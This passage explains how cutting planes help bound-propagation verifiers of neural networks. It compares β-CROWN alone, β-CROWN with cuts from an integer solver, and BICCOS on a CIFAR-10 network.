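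Integer solvers can also supply cutting planes, which are linear constraints linking several neurons that bound propagation can use on the GPU. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on one CIFAR-10 network, CNN-A-Mix, β-CROWN alone verified 42.0% of images, and adding cuts from an integer solver raised this to 47.5%. BICCOS, which derives its cuts from the branch-and-bound search, reached 48.0%, so on this network the verifier didn't need an integer solver to get effective cuts.
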